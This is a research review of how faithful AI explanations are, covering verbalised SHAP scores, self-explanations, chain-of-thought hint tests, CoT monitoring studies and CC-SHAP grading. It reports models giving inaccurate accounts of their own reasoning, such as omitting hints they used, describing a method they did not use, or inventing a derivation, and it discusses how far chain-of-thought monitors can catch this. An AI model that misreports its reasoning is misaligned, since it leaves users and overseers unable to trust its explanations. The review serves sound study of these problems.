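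Some of the remaining failures came from ambiguous wording. If one feature "slightly" improved a team's chances and another gave a "minor" boost, a reader can't tell which mattered more. The system sometimes solved this by calling a feature "the second most impactful", which made the text easier to check. Having five different language models vote on what each text claimed reduced the failures from 3 to 1, but voting made the results worse for some other combinations of models and designs.

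Adding an agent to improve the flow of the text undid most of the gains. This agent suggested changes such as grouping similar features together, which changed their ranking, or reversing a feature's influence to match common sense. In the version that also included a critic with instructions for fixing each error, 28 texts still had errors after two revisions, and rank accuracy fell to 86.0%. Without the flow agent, the same version ended with errors in only 9 texts. Improving the flow can therefore make an explanation less accurate when the network's behavior doesn't fit a smooth or intuitive account.

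### Preferred, but not shown to help

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Martens and others in which general users found a narrative more convincing than the SHAP explanation alone in 93% of cases. The figure was 90% for counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would alter the prediction. The SHAP narratives also tended to improve people's understanding of the model's reasoning by an objective measure, but they did not affect whether people's own decisions agreed with the AI's.

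Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, asked whether well-written texts improve decisions. Their model forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned its SHAP scores into short explanations. The same two language models then acted as the readers, so the study contains no direct evidence about people. They made 2,730 judgments in five experiments, four of which compared accuracy with and without the texts:

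| Task | Correct without text | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Predict how the forecast would respond to changed features | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after seeing five solved examples, with or without texts | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise forecasts based on corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The first three differences could easily be due to chance, although the margins of error are also consistent with a moderate benefit. In those tasks, the readers could see the SHAP scores, so the texts mostly repeated information they already had.

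The last difference is statistically significant. The researchers had altered the electricity use of previous weeks to make it far too low for winter or too high for summer. The texts meant to explain the resulting scores presented them as sensible instead of warning that the data looked wrong. With sound data, the texts raised the share of forecasts that readers correctly called reliable from 95.0% to 98.3%. The texts seem to have made every forecast look more reliable, whether or not it was.

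The remaining experiment tested whether the content of the texts mattered. Accuracy was 47.9% for readers given the right text, 45.8% for those given a text about a different week, and 45.0% for those given none. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.95 with the right text, 3.90 with the wrong one, and 3.81 without a text. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of a text raises confidence. That is possible, but the wrong text's effect on confidence narrowly missed statistical significance, and in the first experiment adding the right text had no clear effect on confidence.

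Marusich and colleagues did test people, but with self-explanations, in which GPT-4o explained its own predictions, rather than verbalised attributions. The 320 participants judged whether a person had a high income or whether a student would pass. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not measurably change participants' accuracy, but they made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

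Together, these studies support the claim that narratives are easier to accept than scores, and perhaps easier to understand. They don't show that verbalised attributions lead to better decisions. The most direct test would be to give people real tasks and compare their decisions when they see accurate verbalised attributions, the scores alone, or no explanation.

### Accurate about the scores

Feldhus and colleagues call a text's agreement with the scores it describes "explainer-faithfulness", and they treat the scores' faithfulness to the model as a separate matter. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues make a similar separation by assuming that the SHAP table is fully faithful to the model. This assumption is reasonable for comparing writers, but a customer who reads that a text is "100% faithful" will probably think it is faithful to the model.

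A bank that sends out such texts can reasonably be expected to name the right features, give their direction and order correctly, and state the baseline for the scores. It should also report how much of the attribution the text leaves out and separate any background knowledge from what the scores contain. An auditor with the full table and a record of how the bank computed it can check all of this without access to the model.

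The auditor can't check the rest of the loan letter in the same way. Van den Bulck and colleagues rightly gave the letter full marks for rank, sign and value accuracy. But the bank has to rerun the model with 18 months instead of 48 to find out whether an 18-month loan would have been approved.

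## What a model's own explanation leaves out

Unlike the loan letter, a self-explanation has no underlying scores for an auditor to check. A language model writes it one token at a time, choosing each from the more likely options, and no step checks the text against the calculation that produced the answer.

Completeness holds by construction for any network, but a self-explanation that names the real causes of one answer may not do so for another answer or another model, so each one has to be tested.

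*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a post hoc explanation as a separate computation, in which the network runs again with the answer already in its input. This second run may use whatever drove the decision, or it may build a plausible story from the answer alone. Barez and colleagues cite research that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The network combined features that work like a lookup table, such as one for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, with others that calculate. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1.

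A chain of thought comes before the answer and joins the prompt in the model's input, so both can affect the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the chain of thought and a shortcut that bypasses it. Information that takes the shortcut can affect the answer without leaving any trace in the chain of thought.

### The hint test

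Nobody has a list of the true causes of a language model's answer to compare an explanation with. Some tests, such as CC-SHAP, use attribution scores instead. The hint test avoids the problem by planting a cause:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
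4. Count how many of the explanations in these cases mention the hint.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced this kind of test. One version reordered the options in a prompt's worked examples so that the correct one was always in the same position. As Barez and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position for the new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The explanations never mentioned the pattern, even when they argued at length for a wrong answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

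Later versions try to ensure that the hint caused the switch. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, uses only wrong hints and only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint. It also replaces multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. A model that abandons its correct answer to a four-option question and picks another at random will pick the hinted option a third of the time. The hint didn't influence that choice, so leaving it out of the explanation isn't unfaithful.

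### Results for newer models

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 models with downloadable weights 498 multiple-choice questions, each with six types of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in their chains of thought in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not clearly acknowledge hints more often.

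These figures depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method counted any explanation that matched certain key phrases as an acknowledgement and sent only the rest to a panel of three language models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by the main judge | Acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|
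| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question include the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor was the most acknowledged source by the second method but the second least acknowledged by the first. Many explanations evidently mention the professor and then present the answer as independently reasoned. Such differences in method may also help explain why Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure. Young's hints were also more explicit, and the model may have changed in the meantime.

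Which part of the output a user reads matters even more. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young thinks models suppress the acknowledgement, but a final answer is often a short summary that would omit most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer usually doesn't learn about the hint.

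Models mention a hint much more reliably when they need to write something down to use it. *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks* (Dhoot and Hao, 2026) compares simple hints with ones that require a calculation, such as converting letters to numbers, adding them and taking the remainder after division by 4. It measures how often a model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, minus how often it gave that answer with no hint. For simple hints, this difference ranged across 11 models from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. For hints that required a calculation, it was at most 5 points.

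METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a model can use a simple clue without writing anything, so there is little reason to expect it to mention the clue. METR examined 21,272 runs with clues too complex to use without a chain of thought, and found only three in which the text plausibly neither showed the reasoning nor mentioned the clue. However, METR had prompted the models to use the clues, which may have encouraged the models to write about them. The need to write out reasoning also doesn't fully explain when models mention clues, because Dhoot and Hao found that models usually mentioned even the hints they could have decoded silently.

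### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B) on three sets of multi-step reasoning questions (OpenbookQA, StrategyQA and ARC-Easy). The hint was a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, or black squares that marked an option. The test flagged about 80% or more of the explanations as unfaithful for every combination of model, dataset and hint, and nearly all for the metadata and the squares. Their July 2026 version adds two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B. The lowest rate in that version is about 65%, for Qwen-3-32B with the professor hint on OpenbookQA.

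The flagged explanations then went through two other tests, Filler Tokens and FUR. Filler Tokens replaces the whole chain of thought with "..." and counts the explanation as faithful if the answer changes. FUR retrains the model to forget one reasoning step at a time. It counts the explanation as faithful if forgetting any step changes the answer the model gives without a chain of thought.

The results varied widely. Filler Tokens passed 61% of Llama-3.2-3B's flagged explanations for the black squares on ARC-Easy, and 72% of Qwen-3-32B's on OpenbookQA. It passed none of the 83 that Gemma-3-4B produced for the professor hint on StrategyQA. FUR passed more than half of Llama-3.2-3B's explanations in every setting, but far fewer of Gemma's in most settings.

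These tests measure whether the text influences the answer, not whether it gives the reader the right reasons. Suppose a hint leads a model to write down a false fact that supports the hinted answer, and the model then relies on that fact. Removing the text would change the answer, so the explanation would pass the Filler Tokens test, but the reader still wouldn't know why the false fact appeared. The disagreement between the tests therefore shows that a flagged explanation may be part of the model's reasoning, but the omission may still be harmful.

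### One explanation or sixteen

If a model leaves out the hint only because it must compress its reasoning, another attempt might include it. Zaman and Srivastava tested this by drawing 128 explanations for each question. Let n be the number whose answer switches to the hinted one, and c the number of those that mention the hint. For each question, they calculated

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

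where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k explanations from n. The fraction is the chance that none of the k explanations mentions the hint, so faithful@k is the chance that at least one does. They averaged this over the questions for which n was at least 32, the largest k they used.

For the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B's average rose to about 0.9 at k = 16, while the averages for the other two small models stayed below 0.5. For the metadata and black-square hints, the average barely rose for any of the three models. In the published version, Llama-3.3-70B also passed 0.8 for the professor hint by k = 32, and Qwen-3-32B improved with all three hints. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the unfaithfulness measured by the hint test is actually omission.

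Faithful@k can be high even when very few explanations mention the hint. If 40 explanations switch to the hinted answer and 4 of them mention the hint, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is 0.88. A user normally sees one explanation, so faithful@1 is the relevant figure.

Zaman and Srivastava give two unconvincing replies to the objection that faithful@k merely picks out the occasional faithful explanation. The first is that this account doesn't fit the steady rise in faithful@k as k grows, but faithful@k can never fall as k grows, whatever the reason for the mentions. The second is that random faithfulness should produce similar growth for every type of hint, but the curves could differ because their starting rates do. In the original hint test, about 18% of Gemma's explanations mentioned the professor, but only about 0.5% mentioned the metadata. If, for each type of hint, every explanation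 had the same independent chance of mentioning it, these rates would give scores of about 0.96 and 0.08 at k = 16, which is close to the pattern they found.

The experiment also doesn't test their suggestion that tight token limits cause the omissions, because they sampled more explanations instead of longer ones. They avoided longer ones because models may stop early regardless of the limit.

Another weakness is the language model that judged whether explanations mentioned the hint. On 100 cases that Zaman and Srivastava labelled by hand, its precision was 36% and its recall 31%, which means that it reported 14 mentions, of which 5 were real, and missed 11. The missed mentions don't explain the disagreement with Filler Tokens and FUR, which remained when the researchers kept only explanations without any words from the hint. But faithful@k requires only one reported mention among k explanations,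 so the chance of a false report raising the score grows with k. The judge made nine false reports among the 84 explanations that didn't mention the hint. If such errors were random, they alone would raise faithful@16 to about 0.84. The flat curves show that the judge was not this unreliable for every hint, but its effect on the professor curve is unknown.

Sampling many explanations could still help an auditor. Sixteen explanations from Gemma would usually reveal a professor's influence, which the auditor could then confirm by removing the hint, but they would rarely reveal the influence of the metadata.

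### Influence that passes through the text

Causal mediation analysis provides better support for Zaman and Srivastava. It splits a hint's effect between the two routes by combining prompts and chains of thought from different runs. Let p(prompt, text) be the probability of the hinted answer, x the original prompt, xₕ the prompt with the hint, and c and cₕ the chains of thought that the model wrote for each. The two effects, averaged over questions, are

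direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the original prompt and text. If adding the hint to the prompt without changing the text raises the probability to 0.40, the direct effect is 0.30. If keeping the original prompt but swapping in the text produced with the hint raises it to 0.35, the indirect effect is 0.25.

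The researchers applied this analysis to explanations that did not mention the hint. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was significantly different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger for black squares. The text also influenced the answer by making the other options less likely. So these explanations affected the model's answer and were not just added after it had settled on one.

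In one published example, the explanation treats an electrical path as a physical path that has to stay clear. In another, it skips glaciers and grasslands, options the model considered when it had no hint. A reader can find these faults in the text but can't tell from it that a hint led to them. Where the direct effect is large, part of the hint's influence bypasses the text.

*What Would Falsify It?* points out that a post hoc explanation may leave out a factor because the computation that wrote the explanation never used that factor, or because it used the factor without naming it. The transcript is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking inside the network.

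### When an omission misleads

Besides omitting real causes, a model's explanation can misstate the cause by giving one that did not operate. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 is a misstatement. Barez and colleagues describe another, in which a model was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, inventing some of the arithmetic, but an analysis of its internals found that the written steps had little effect on the answer.

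Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. But in the cases kept in the hint test, the omitted factor decided the answer. An explanation that gives three facts in favour of B implies that those facts were enough. If the model would have answered A without the professor's opinion, they were not enough, and a reader who relies on the explanation will wrongly expect B when that opinion is absent.

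When a model explains a choice by stating a principle, the explanation can mislead anyone trying to predict what the model will do in related cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes a dilemma in which four men die if GPT-5.2 does nothing and four women die if it acts. GPT-5.2 chose to do nothing, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. Every model that used this explanation to predict GPT-5.2's behaviour in a related case got it wrong. About 7% of the explanations from leading models misled every predictor, compared with about 15% of those from two small models.

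Barez and colleagues argue against treating a chain of thought as an explanation of the model. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using the technique also present it as a way to interpret models, including 16 of 42 on medicine. In their example, a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, and according to the chain of thought there are no obstacles. Engineers who believed this would look for the wrong fault. Barez and colleagues would still use chain of thought for communication, but they want to check it with methods that test the model's internals.

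Barez and colleagues disagree with Zaman and Srivastava less than the titles of their papers suggest. Barez and colleagues ask only for the critical causes, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that every chain of thought is faithful. They disagree about what to conclude when an explanation leaves out a factor that changed the answer. Barez and colleagues have the stronger position for someone who wants to know why the model gave that answer, because the missing factor is what that person most needs to know.

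### How much an explanation should name

One sentence can explain the toy model completely. In a language model, changing almost any token in the prompt slightly changes the probability of the answer, so nearly every token has a non-zero attribution score. A verbal explanation that covered all these tokens and their interactions would be far longer than the prompt. A chain of thought could never be complete, because each sentence added to it also influences the answer and would itself need explaining.

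The demand for an exhaustive explanation is also ambiguous until someone decides what counts as a factor, what replaces it when it is absent, and how large an effect has to be. Once those choices are fixed, the idea is coherent, but the resulting explanation would be useless to a reader. An explanation can inform people without giving the whole causal history, as Lewis and Railton held, so a sensible standard has to specify which omissions are acceptable.

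Cheah and colleagues offer one. They insert a factor into the input, and the explanation should mention it if and only if it changes the decision:

| | Explanation mentions the factor | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Factor changes the decision | Faithful | Unfaithful omission |
| Factor doesn't change the decision | Unfaithful claim of influence | Faithful |

The hint test covers only the first row. A model that mentioned every hint, whether or not it used it, would score perfectly on the test but fail in the second row. A developer who rewarded only mentions could end up training such a model.

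The same rule can apply to words already in the input if a tester removes them instead of inserting them. In the toy model, deleting either word from "not good" changes the verdict, and the explanation "'not' reverses 'good'" mentions both. But the rule can miss redundant causes. If a professor and the metadata both point to B, and either would be enough, removing only one changes nothing, so the explanation need not mention either. Removing both together reveals their effect, but the number of possible groups to test doubles with each added factor. The rule also allows an explanation to omit a factor that raises the probability of an answer from 10% to 45% without changing the decision.

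METR proposes a looser standard, under which a chain of thought is faithful if it either shows every major step or acknowledges the clue. In METR's example, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model claims to have seen the multiplication in a dream, then works through the sum to 23. This chain of thought meets the standard because it shows every major step, although the claim about the dream is false. The standard may be good enough for someone monitoring a model for suspicious calculations, but not for a user who wants to know where the answer came from.

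*Faithfulness as Information Flow* doesn't require an explanation to mention a hint either. It requires the chain of thought to contain the information relevant to the answer and to help cause the answer, with no shortcut bypassing it. This would rule out an explanation that had no part in the decision, but not necessarily one that a hint had steered towards a false fact. It can't apply to a post hoc explanation, which comes too late to affect the answer.

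People who use a model for a particular purpose can decide in advance which factors to test. A bank that used a language model to assess loan applications could choose the applicant's sex, age and postcode, and any opinion the loan officer typed into the prompt. It could then change each factor, alone and in combination, and check whether the model's explanation names the ones that change the decision.

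## Grading verbal explanations against attributions

Attribution scores could be used to grade verbal explanations. Unlike in the hint test, a tester wouldn't have to plant a cause, because every feature already in the input has a score. Some researchers check whether the explanation names the features with high scores. Others compute a second list of scores for the words of the explanation and compare it with the list for the answer.

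### Naming the right features

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compared SHAP scores with what three small language models reported about their own use of loan data. Each prompt listed 21 facts about a loan application, and the model estimated the chance that the borrower would repay. The researchers computed SHAP scores for 250 applications, using about 440 model runs for each. They also gave the model each feature's name and asked whether the feature's effect would be positive, negative or neutral.

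The paper discusses two features in detail. In the explanations from all three models, a high ratio of debt to income counts against the borrower. The SHAP scores matched this for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, but Gemma-2-9B's scores were positive at high ratios. For the loan's sub-grade, a rating of its risk, the explanations matched the scores for all three models. According to the abstract, the self-explanations "often fail to align" with SHAP, but one of these six comparisons is a mismatch.

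A follow-up, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025), supports the abstract better. It tested four models on predicting bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of financial licences. For each numeric feature, the researchers calculated the correlation between its values and its SHAP scores. They called the effect positive if the correlation was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1, and neutral otherwise. This is more sensible than reading the sign of a single score. In the car-insurance example, the premium rises with the car's age, and so do the scores across many customers, yet a three-year-old car scored −20.

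| Model | Agreement with SHAP when giving only a label | Agreement when also giving a short reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Random guessing would give 33%. The figures are based on only 47 features in total and vary a lot between tasks. When Mistral gave reasons, it agreed with SHAP on 4 of 20 bankruptcy features and 7 of 12 loan features.

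AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models rate a feature by its name, since words like "profit" sound favourable. They suggest replacing the names in the prompts with neutral labels to reduce this bias. Another problem is that the question doesn't mention any particular company or loan. A model that calls income "positive" is making a general claim, whereas the SHAP scores come from individual predictions. The mismatches show that these models describe their own tendencies poorly, but not how well they explain individual decisions.

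A model's own scores for what influenced a specific decision can also be unreliable. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) had three language models decide whether two database records described the same thing and score how much each field or word contributed to the decision. The scores were often unstable and only weakly faithful. When asked how they had produced the scores, the models described different procedures.

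### Effects and mentions

Most explanations in ordinary sentences don't give scores, so a tester can only observe whether they mention a feature. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, built a grade from this. They insert a random adjective or adverb into the input, measure how far the model's prediction moves, and check whether the new explanation contains the word. The movement is the total variation distance,

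TVD = ½ Σ |P(label) − Q(label)|

where P and Q are the label's probabilities before and after the insertion, and the sum runs over all labels. In one example, Llama 2 70B had to decide whether "The horses are scrawny" followed from a description of a carriage ride. Adding "joyous" to the description moved the prediction by 0.7, and the explanation mentioned "joyous". The grade is the correlation, over many insertions, between the distance and whether the explanation mentions the word.

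These effects don't come from an attribution method, but they avoid one of its difficulties. The original text is the baseline, and only one word differs from it, so no rule is needed to divide the change among words. But the grade covers only words that the researchers added.

Using a correlation also prevents a model from passing by repeating its whole input. That was possible in an earlier test by Atanasova and others, which counted how often explanations left out an inserted word that had changed the answer. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama 2 70B came fairly close to doing this. Its explanations left out only 24.1% of the words that changed the answer, but the correlation was just 0.08 because they also mentioned most of the other inserted words. On a task about pairs of sentences, its explanations left out more of the words that changed the answer, 29.3%, but the correlation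 was higher, at 0.41.

The correlation has its own weakness, which is that it depends on how often an insertion changes the answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) found this when they tested 75 models in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*. Suppose explanations mention 60% of the words that change the answer and 10% of those that don't. If the two kinds of word are equally common, the correlation between changing the answer and being mentioned is 0.52. If, for every word that changes the answer, a hundred don't, the same explanations score 0.16. On one dataset, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B. When so few insertions change the answer, unnecessary mentions lower the correlation much more than omissions do, so short explanations score higher.

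They solve this by requesting explanations of several lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive. For each length, they plot the share of important words mentioned against the share of unimportant ones, and use the area under the curve as the grade. The grade is 0.5 if the mentions carry no information and 1 if they are perfect, however rare the important words are. Within each model family, larger models did better than smaller ones.

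Some of the words that affect a model's answer are ones a person would not suspect. Qwen 2.5 72B was given a description of a man sweeping the ground while another person entered a building, and was asked whether the man was outdoors. It gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When the building was described as "greyish", it gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8%, but its explanation mentioned only the sweeping.

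Matching words is a crude way to grade an explanation, since "'not' reverses 'good'" and "'good' reverses 'not'" mention the same words and would get the same grade. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that an illogical explanation can score well if it contains the right words. They later warned that a model trained to improve such a grade might learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs.

### CC-SHAP step by step

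Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, avoid the problem of interpreting the text. Their measure, CC-SHAP, compares the input tokens that made the answer likely with those that made the explanation likely. They call agreement between the two self-consistency. The calculation has five steps:

1. Take one token of the answer and compute the Shapley value φⱼ of every input token j, using the probability of the answer token as the output. By completeness, these values add up to its probability given the whole input, minus its probability when all the input tokens are masked.
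2. Divide each value by the sum of the absolute values, which gives the ratio rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ|φᵢ|. The ratio lies between −1 and 1 and keeps the sign of the score.
3. Repeat this for every token of the answer, and average the ratios for each input token. Call the averages aⱼ.
4. Do the same for the tokens of the explanation to get a second list, eⱼ. Only tokens from the original input count, not those of the request for an explanation.
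5. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists, Σaⱼeⱼ / (√Σaⱼ² × √Σeⱼ²). It is 1 if the lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposites.

CC-SHAP estimates the Shapley values from a sample of sets. It measures the probability of a fixed text instead of generating a new answer for each set, so its estimates are not affected by the randomness that Naudot and colleagues had to deal with.

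The division in step 2 discards the change in output that completeness had preserved. Scores of 1.5 and −0.5 become ratios of 0.75 and −0.25, and so do scores of 0.015 and −0.005, although the first pair accounts for a change of 1 and the second for a change of 0.01. Parcalabescu and Frank divide the scores because the probabilities of different tokens change by different amounts, which makes the raw scores hard to compare.

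When the answer is one token, the division doesn't change the grade, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on the scale of a list. In a longer text, the division gives every token equal weight, including tokens that barely depend on the input. Suppose the answer's ratios are 0.75 and −0.25, and the explanation has two tokens. One has scores of 0.6 and −0.2, which give the same ratios as the answer. The other is a filler word with scores of 0.001 and 0.001, which become 0.5 and 0.5. The explanation's average ratios are 0.625 and 0.125, and their cosine similarity to the answer's ratios is 0.87. Averaging the scores without dividing them would have given a similarity of almost exactly 1.

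### A correct explanation with a low grade

Suppose a language model treats "not good" as the toy model does and labels it "negative". A low sentiment score favours this label, so each word's score changes sign, from −1.5 to 1.5 for "not" and from 0.5 to −0.5 for "good". The ratios are 0.75 for "not" and −0.25 for "good".

The model explains that "'not' reverses 'good'". It needs both words to write this, so let us assume that each contributes equally and the explanation's ratios are 0.5 and 0.5. The similarity is then

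(0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.5) / (√(0.75² + 0.25²) × √(0.5² + 0.5²)) ≈ 0.45

The explanation is exactly right about the toy model, but its grade is less than half of the maximum. The two lists differ on "good" because one measures the word's effect on the label and the other measures its effect on the explanation. Averaged over the two orderings, "good" makes the label "negative" less likely. The word also makes a sentence about "good" more likely, regardless of what is said about it.

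A false explanation can score higher than the correct one. Suppose the model writes "'not' is a complaint wherever it appears", and this explanation depends only on "not". Its ratios are 1 and 0, and the similarity is 0.95. Ignoring the signs of the scores would raise the correct explanation's similarity to 0.89, which is still lower.

Changing the baseline can raise the similarity from 0.45 to 1 for the same answer and explanation. If the baseline is the text "good", then the word "good" doesn't change and scores 0 in both lists. That leaves only "not", and the similarity is 1 as long as "not" makes both the label and the explanation more likely.

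Parcalabescu and Frank argue that similar contributions are a necessary condition for faithfulness. In the example, the correct explanation meets this condition only if 0.45 counts as similar. The assumed ratios might not occur in a real model, but nothing in the method prevents them.

### The first comparison of tests

Parcalabescu and Frank applied CC-SHAP and a set of existing tests to 11 models and 5 tasks, with 100 examples per task. The models, from GPT-2 to Falcon-40B, are all long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest. In the three tasks of the main comparison, the average CC-SHAP scores lay between −0.21 and 0.35, so the two lists had little in common. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral usually scored higher than the versions without chat training, and larger models did not clearly score higher than smaller ones.

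The existing tests gave conflicting results. On the sentence-pair task, 1% of Llama 2 7B's explanations counted as faithful under one test and 65% under another. GPT-2 often scored exactly 0% or 100%, because it gave the same answer however the researchers edited its input.

Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that all these tests, including their own, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because none of them examines the calculation inside the model. A model might produce its answer and its explanation through separate calculations that happen to respond to the same words. Parcalabescu and Frank present CC-SHAP as a step towards measuring faithfulness, since it at least traces how the input affects each output.

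They also count the stability of CC-SHAP as an advantage. When they repeated the tests, the models wrote different explanations, but the scores barely changed. That makes the results easier to reproduce, but it is also a reason to doubt the scores, because they can't depend much on what the explanations say.

One way to validate such a measure is to build a model whose explanations should be more faithful and see whether the grade rises. Ambsdorf's master's thesis, *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2022), tried this before CC-SHAP existed. It used a system that answers questions about pictures, with one module for answers and another for explanations, and measured the cosine similarity between the integrated-gradients scores for the two. Ambsdorf then removed inputs that let the explanation module write a plausible reason without using the answer module's work. On one dataset, the similarity rose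 for the text but not for the picture. On the other, it didn't rise as expected for either. Without an independent test, we can't tell whether the measure missed a real improvement or the change failed to make the explanations more faithful.

Researchers still use CC-SHAP. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) uses it as one measure of how storing a model's parameters less precisely affects the model's explanations.

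### Different methods, different grades

CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example, so Parcalabescu and Frank could test only a few hundred. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* used faster methods to build a benchmark of more than 85,000 decisions and 428,000 explanations. Two Llama models answered multiple-choice questions from four datasets and wrote five explanations for each answer.

The researchers computed the scores with LIME and with layer integrated gradients, which applies integrated gradients to a layer inside the model. LIME does not guarantee completeness, because its linear formula only has to match the model's outputs approximately.

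They compared the lists by cosine similarity and by Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores. For m tokens without ties, it is

1 − 6 Σ dⱼ² / (m(m² − 1))

where dⱼ is the difference between token j's ranks in the two lists. The table shows the average grades for two of the datasets.

| Model and dataset | LIME, cosine | LIME, rank | Integrated gradients, cosine | Integrated gradients, rank |
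|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ECQA | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ECQA | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC-Easy | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

The choice of attribution method affects both the size of the grades and their order. On ECQA, the smaller model has the better rank correlation with LIME, but the larger model does with integrated gradients. The larger model's rank correlation is better on ECQA than on ARC-Easy with LIME, and worse with integrated gradients.

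The researchers prefer rank correlation because it separates explanations more clearly. For the larger model on ECQA, the worst and best of five explanations had average LIME grades of 0.05 and 0.32 by rank, but 0.08 and 0.09 by cosine. However, random errors in the scores would also spread the grades, so a wide spread does not show that a measure is accurate. Rank correlation also discards even more of the attribution than cosine similarity. Swapping two tokens with adjacent ranks that both score almost 0 lowers the grade as much as swapping the two most important ones.

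The most worrying result suggests that knowing which individual explanation LIME ranks first reveals almost nothing about which one integrated gradients will rank first. When the two methods ranked the same five explanations for 10,880 ECQA answers, they put the same one first about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. The paper calls this moderate agreement, but two random rankings of five items would also share a first choice 20% of the time, and their top threes would overlap by 60% on average.

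The grades don't help identify wrong answers either. Average grades for correct and incorrect answers differed by about 0.01 at most, and not in a consistent direction.

### Training on the grades

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* also tested whether training can raise the grades. For each question, the researchers took the explanations with the best and worst rank correlations. They used these pairs for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make a preferred text more likely relative to a rejected one.

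With LIME scores on ECQA, the larger model's average grade rose from 0.18 to 0.21, and the average for the worst of five explanations from 0.05 to 0.08. Accuracy on the questions changed by no more than 1.5% in the main experiments. Training only on the best explanations, with no rejected ones for comparison, lowered the average grade to 0.11. The improvement carried over to other sets of questions, where grades rose by roughly 10% to 14%.

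These figures apply when the trained model produces both the answers and the explanations, so some of the gain may come from changes in how it answers. An auditor usually needs explanations of an existing model's answers. When the trained version of the smaller model explained the original version's answers, its average LIME grade on ECQA rose by only 0.6%, compared with 9.7% when it explained its own. The larger model did better, with gains of 11% and 13%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a model from another family, the grade for the worst explanations barely changed and the median fell slightly.

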